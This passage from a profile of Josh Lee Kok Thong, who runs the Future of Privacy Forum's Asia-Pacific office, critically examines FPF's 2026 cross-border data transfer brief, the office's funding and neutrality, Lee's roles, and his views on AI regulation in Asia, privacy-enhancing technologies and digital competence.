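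Paulger also found new restrictions in some countries and looser rules in others. Bangladesh now requires a company that stores personal data in a foreign cloud to keep a synchronised copy at home. India can order its most significant data users to keep certain data in the country. China has loosened its rules for routine business by exempting many everyday transfers, and some free trade zones have gone further. In Beijing's zone, a retailer can send abroad ordinary membership data on up to five million people without a government security assessment, compared with one million under the national rules.

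The fourth trend is towards requiring companies to assess the risks of a transfer. Vietnam and Malaysia clearly do this. Paulger also cites Sri Lanka and Thailand, but Sri Lanka's requirement is only a draft, and the detailed section on Thailand does not describe one.

The fifth trend is regional cooperation, for which the evidence is mixed. ASEAN has published guides comparing its model contract with others, but its members were still negotiating a digital economy agreement that would cover transfers. The last trend is stronger enforcement. The evidence for it is higher maximum penalties, such as Brunei's fines of up to 10% of local turnover for larger businesses. The brief includes no case in which a regulator fined a company over a transfer.

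The brief covers 12 jurisdictions, all with sections in its appendix: Australia, Bangladesh, Brunei, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand and Vietnam. Its comparison table has only nine, and its executive summary lists 11. The announcement, Future of Privacy Forum's *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers in the APAC Region*, lists nine but gives the total as 14, a figure Koek and Curatella (2026) repeat in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*. That figure probably comes from the table of contents, which has 14 lines for the appendix, including the regional headings "South Asia" and "Southeast Asia".

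FPF called this a significant increase from the six jurisdictions in 2023. Twelve is also a significant increase, but the new edition has no sections on Japan or South Korea, two of the region's largest economies, which the 2023 edition covered. The 2023 edition credits lawyers and academics from outside FPF with checking its accuracy, while the 2026 edition credits only Paulger and Lee. One passage on Indonesia describes the position as of September 2025, ten months before publication. The brief is a good guide to each country's rules, but a company should check the current law before relying on it and treat the regional trends it describes with more caution.

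### Events, funding and neutrality

FPF APAC also brings regulators and companies together, often in private. At the Singapore Data Festival in July 2026, it held a lunch for senior privacy staff and a closed roundtable for regulators, and it organised a panel on AI agents with the security company CrowdStrike. The panel drew officials from Singapore, the Philippines, Dubai and Luxembourg, which suggests Lee's office can attract senior people.

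Companies help support this work. FPF APAC has a membership group for businesses active in the region, the Asia-Pacific Council, whose members advise on the office's activities. Serving members is part of the staff's job. When FPF advertised a policy post in Singapore, it listed research and writing among the duties, along with making sure that members "derive strategic value from their membership" and helping to find new ones.

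Rajah & Tann, a large Singapore law firm, also supports the office. The firm agreed to host it in 2021 and, as part of the agreement, made Girot an adviser to its technology team. It presented the partnership as a sign of its commitment to clients who need help with data protection, a growing part of its business. Lee has also been an adviser there. The firm did not put a value on the arrangement in its announcement, and Future of Privacy Forum describes it only as "ad hoc" and administrative. The firm and the office remain close. The 2026 lunch took place in the firm's main boardroom, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Singapore Data Festival 2026* (2026).

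FPF promises that the office will observe "strict neutrality" between countries, organisations and regulatory models. It also says it does not lobby or defend its members' interests. There is no documented complaint that the Singapore office has broken this promise, and its publications do not argue for a particular company's position.

But the promise does not prevent members from influencing which subjects the office chooses or whom it invites to discuss them. At the 2026 festival, FPF, Rajah & Tann and SAL held an event on biometric data and wearable devices. The four panellists came from SAL, Rajah & Tann, Meta and the UK's data protection regulator. None represented a consumer or civil society group, although one of the main issues was the privacy of bystanders a device might record. Koek and Curatella reported that the panel thought existing data protection principles were broad enough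 to cover such devices. They also acknowledged that Singapore's exceptions may leave bystanders with little recourse.

FPF APAC also favors making countries' rules more compatible, and it describes greater convergence as part of its mission. Many governments in the region want this too, and ASEAN has its own projects to achieve it. Still, convergence would particularly help multinational companies, which otherwise have to follow different rules in each country.

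## What does he do now, and what does he argue about AI and data?

Lee still runs FPF's Asia-Pacific office, and he also teaches, writes and advises. Most of the evidence for his views on AI and data comes from a few interviews and other people's summaries of his talks. In the talks, he usually describes what governments are doing and seldom says which of them is right.

### Posts and academic work

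His position at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is the only one with evidence from the second half of 2026. FPF listed him on its staff page in late August, and IAPP (2026), the professional body for privacy specialists, listed him under the same title as a speaker at its Asia Forum in July.

The evidence for his other posts is older. SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Seminar by Josh Lee Kok Thong* (2025) introduces him as a Senior Research Affiliate. *Singapore’s effortless digital habits obscure a real issue*, an undated interview in the Singapore business magazine The Peak, calls him an adjunct lecturer at SMU. The interview refers to a government guide to privacy technology as already issued, while Ang and Akash (2025), in *FPF at PDP Week 2025*, described the guide as a draft in July 2025, so the interview is probably later.

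The latest evidence for his roles at Rajah & Tann and ALITA is an undated TechLaw.Fest biography. It probably dates from 2024 or later, because it mentions his place in the Asia Society's 2024 class of young fellows.

| Role | Latest evidence | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing Director for Asia-Pacific, FPF | Late August 2026 | Current |
| Adjunct teacher of AI law, policy and ethics, SMU | Undated interview, probably from after July 2025 | Probably current |
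| Senior Research Affiliate, SMU Centre for Digital Law | March 2025 | Unconfirmed since |
| Adviser on technology, media and telecommunications, Rajah & Tann Asia | Undated biography, probably 2024 or later | Rests on an older biography |
| Director, ALITA | The same biography | Rests on an older biography |

FPF's staff biography also lists a research role at NUS and some memberships, including the SAL subcommittee on robotics and AI, and a working group of the engineering body IEEE that is writing a standard on how organisations govern AI. FPF has not updated much of the biography since 2022, so these roles may have lapsed.

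Lee's main academic publication is "Technology and the Legal Profession", a chapter he wrote with Jerrold Soh and Gregory Vijayendran for the book *Law and Technology in Singapore*. Soh, the first-named author, also edited ALITA's 2020 report with Lee. Soh's CV, *Jerrold Soh Tsin Howe* (Singapore Management University, 2026), lists the chapter in both the 2021 edition and the second edition of 2025. The chapter is about legal technology, an older interest of Lee's.

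### What worries him about AI

Lee was optimistic about AI when Chua and Htoo interviewed him in 2021. *The Sentient Machine*, a book by the computer scientist Amir Husain, had inspired him. He understood Husain to argue that people exist to pursue knowledge. On that view, AI can bring people closer to their purpose and need not replace them. Lee expected people working with AI to achieve more than either could alone.

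He also thought that people were worrying about the wrong thing because the media usually portray AI as humanlike robots that out-think them. For him, the "real questions" were whether AI systems are fair, whether anyone can explain their decisions, and how a person can stay in control of a task without giving up the gains from automation. The last is a dilemma. If a bank's staff recheck every loan application that its software has screened, the software saves them little time, but if nobody checks, a biased model could turn away good customers for months.

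Lee pointed out that Singapore had raised these issues in its Model AI Governance Framework, which he had helped draft. He was a government official at the time, so his answer is hard to separate from official policy. He gave it when GPT-3 was still new, so it is weak evidence of how he would rank the risks now. A search found no statement from him on catastrophic AI risk.

He was also concerned about over-reliance. He said that even trained people depend so much on their tools that they can no longer think without them, and he wondered whether AI might weaken people's natural understanding or instincts. He cited "numerous cases" but described none. The concern is plausible, and over-reliance would make the human control he hopes for harder to achieve, because a supervisor who can no longer do a task will struggle to notice when the AI does it badly.

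### Regulators and AI laws in Asia

When Lee joined the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in 2022, he told it that three shifts were changing data protection in the region. The first was demographic. He said that countries such as China, India and Indonesia had some of the world's youngest and fastest-growing populations. This was wrong about China, whose population was ageing and began to shrink that year. He also said that young people who cared how companies used their data would push governments to pass or update privacy laws.

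The technological shift was the growth of industries that depend on personal data, such as financial and health technology. He thought this growth made public trust more important. The regulatory shift was that the region's regulators had become "increasingly confident" about designing rules to suit themselves. He expected this to make the law less predictable for companies.

His point about regulators has held up best. He returned to it at the IAPP's 2025 summit in Washington, where he called the region "a huge experimental lens for AI regulation" (Valentino, 2025, *FPF Experts Take The Stage at the 2025 IAPP Global Privacy Summit*). He predicted more regulation and more variety, and said the region would be "very influential".

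Valentino also reported the panel's view that most governments in the region preferred not to pass binding AI laws and regulated particular aspects of AI instead. Singapore, for example, focused on the use of personal data. The panel described South Korea as promoting its industry. That understates the country's regulation, because its parliament had passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2024. Valentino's summary covers all four speakers, so it may not reflect what Lee said.

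FPF's analyses of the South Korean and Japanese laws are a better test of his remark. Lee contributed to the South Korean analysis but was not an author, and FPF does not credit him on the Japanese one.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that reads scans. Under South Korea's AI law, the tool would probably count as "high-impact", because healthcare is one of the sectors the law names. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the company would need a risk management plan, a way to explain the tool's results, human oversight and records of its safety measures. If the company ignored an order to correct a breach, the government could fine it up to 30 million won, or about US$21,000.

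Japan's law would require much less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that the company would only have to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, and that there are no penalties. Japanese news outlets have reported that the government could probably name companies in serious cases, which might still worry a firm that depends on its reputation.

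So Lee was right about the variety. "Experimental" is a more generous description, since there were no results to compare when he spoke. Japan's parliament passed its law only in May 2025, and South Korea's law took effect only in January 2026. It is also too early to call the region influential. FPF describes South Korea's duties for high-impact systems as "EU-style", which suggests that Europe has influenced Asia to some extent.

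FPF concluded that the EU, Japan and South Korea want similar things from AI, such as fairness and safety, and differ mainly in the legal tools they use. Lee had made a similar point in 2021. When he began working on AI policy in 2019, governments were still debating ethical principles, but two years later he thought they had broadly agreed on them.

In July 2025 he spoke about the new laws to around 200 people from industry at a Singapore workshop that FPF ran with IMDA. He compared developments in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam with those in the EU, the United States and Latin America, and explained how existing rules on consent and data breaches also apply to AI. Ang and Akash, then interns in his office, recorded the topics he covered but no opinion from him on any of the laws.

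### Personal data and AI agents

Two days later, Lee said on an IAPP panel that regulators in Japan and South Korea were considering changing their data protection laws to give companies more legal grounds for using personal data, so that developers would have more of it to train good AI systems.

A South Korean bill shows what this could mean. Hospitals collect records to treat patients, and using those records to train AI is a different purpose. Under the bill, as Future of Privacy Forum describes it, a developer could use such data if anonymising it would make it hard to use, proper safeguards were in place, the risk to patients was minimal, and the developer had an acceptable aim. The data protection regulator would have to confirm that all these conditions were met.

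"Fostering AI innovation" would count as an acceptable aim, so that condition would exclude few developers. Protection would come mainly from the limit on risk and the regulator's check. Ang and Akash report only that Lee described such changes, so it is unclear whether he supports them. His opinion would be useful because FPF promotes both privacy and new technology, which can conflict here.

He is enthusiastic about privacy-enhancing technologies, which he described to The Peak as a way to use information "without actually seeing it". In federated learning, for instance, several hospitals can train a shared model without pooling their patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model.

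At a Singapore summit on these tools in July 2025, Lee interviewed Fabio Bruno of INTERPOL, the international police organisation. Bruno said police forces were exploring homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data while it stays encrypted. It could help them make preliminary checks before a full investigation, with less delay and intrusion. Lee and Bruno also discussed two obstacles: data protection regulators differ in how well they understand and accept the tools, and senior managers have to be persuaded to pay for them.

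Lee's views on sending data abroad are harder to find, although he often chairs discussions of the subject. IAPP's *Shifting Sands* (2025), the programme for a panel he moderated that July, described a "decisive shift toward data sovereignty" in Asia, meaning that governments want more control over data from their own countries. The panellists were more hopeful. Yeong Zee Kin said regulators often relax their rules once local businesses expand overseas, and cited ASEAN's model contracts as a sign of progress. Arianne Jimenez of Meta urged companies to tell regulators about the difficulties they face. A search found no statement from Lee himself on ASEAN's approach.

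In his most recent recorded talk, in July 2026, he joined speakers from Meta, CrowdStrike and a law firm to discuss AI agents and the security of application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data or actions from one another. An agent arranging a business trip might use one API to read a calendar and another to book a flight. If a company has lost track of an API, it may not notice when an agent, or an attacker who has taken control of the agent, uses that API to copy customer records.

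Koek and Curatella summarised that panel as a whole and did not quote Lee. They also reported that most guests at FPF's private lunch the same week thought agents were still tools and that the people using them remained responsible for the results. They did not report whether Lee shared this view.

### Digital competence

Lee made his fullest argument in his interview with The Peak, where he said many Singaporeans are "digitally familiar, not digitally savvy", meaning that they use technology easily without knowing much about how it works. He first noticed this among his law students, who moved comfortably between online platforms but struggled to explain where their data went. He had been more positive in 2022, when he told FPF that the region's young people were "highly digitally-savvy" and careful about their information. That description covered the whole region, but Singapore is one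 of the places where one would most expect it to fit.

He argued that familiarity makes people overconfident, which leads them to take risks such as clicking on unknown links. The article supports this with a 2022 survey by an NUS institute that studies how the public understands risk. The survey found that Singaporeans under 25 were more susceptible to scams than those over 65. The researchers linked this to optimism bias, the belief that bad things happen to other people, which Lee called "a classic blind spot".

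The survey is good evidence that being at ease online does not protect people from scams. It gives less support to Lee's remedy of teaching people how technology works. People over 65 probably know less than students about how apps handle data, yet they were less susceptible. They may be more suspicious, or spend less time where scammers look for victims.

Lee sees the same overconfidence in companies whose leaders think they are ready for new technology because their staff are comfortable with Slack or Teams. The article gives two examples. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent HK$200 million to fraudsters after a deepfaked video call. The year before, Samsung engineers put internal source code into a public AI tool, and the company then banned such tools. Lee said the underlying problem was a lack of structured governance. He also criticised companies for buying systems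 without understanding how they handle data.

Samsung is the better example because its engineers were presumably skilled with technology and still sent confidential material outside the company. Clear rules and training might have stopped them. At Arup, a rule that staff must confirm large payments through a separate channel would have helped much more than knowing where data goes. Both cases support Lee's call for better governance, but neither involved a board that had bought a system it did not understand.

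That matters because his main advice is for boards. "Governance must be informed, not delegated", he said, arguing that directors who don't understand the systems they buy cannot oversee them properly. Taken literally, this asks too much, since directors routinely oversee work they could not do themselves and rely on specialists to explain it. Lee's practical suggestion is more modest. He wants directors to be as curious as a sensible app user, who asks how the app makes money, what data it collects and who can see that data.

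Panellists at the workshop he moderated in July 2025 suggested that, before buying an AI product, a company could read the model card, a document in which the developer discloses key measures of the model's performance. The company could then write safeguards into the contract and introduce the product in stages, so that any problems appear while few people are using it.
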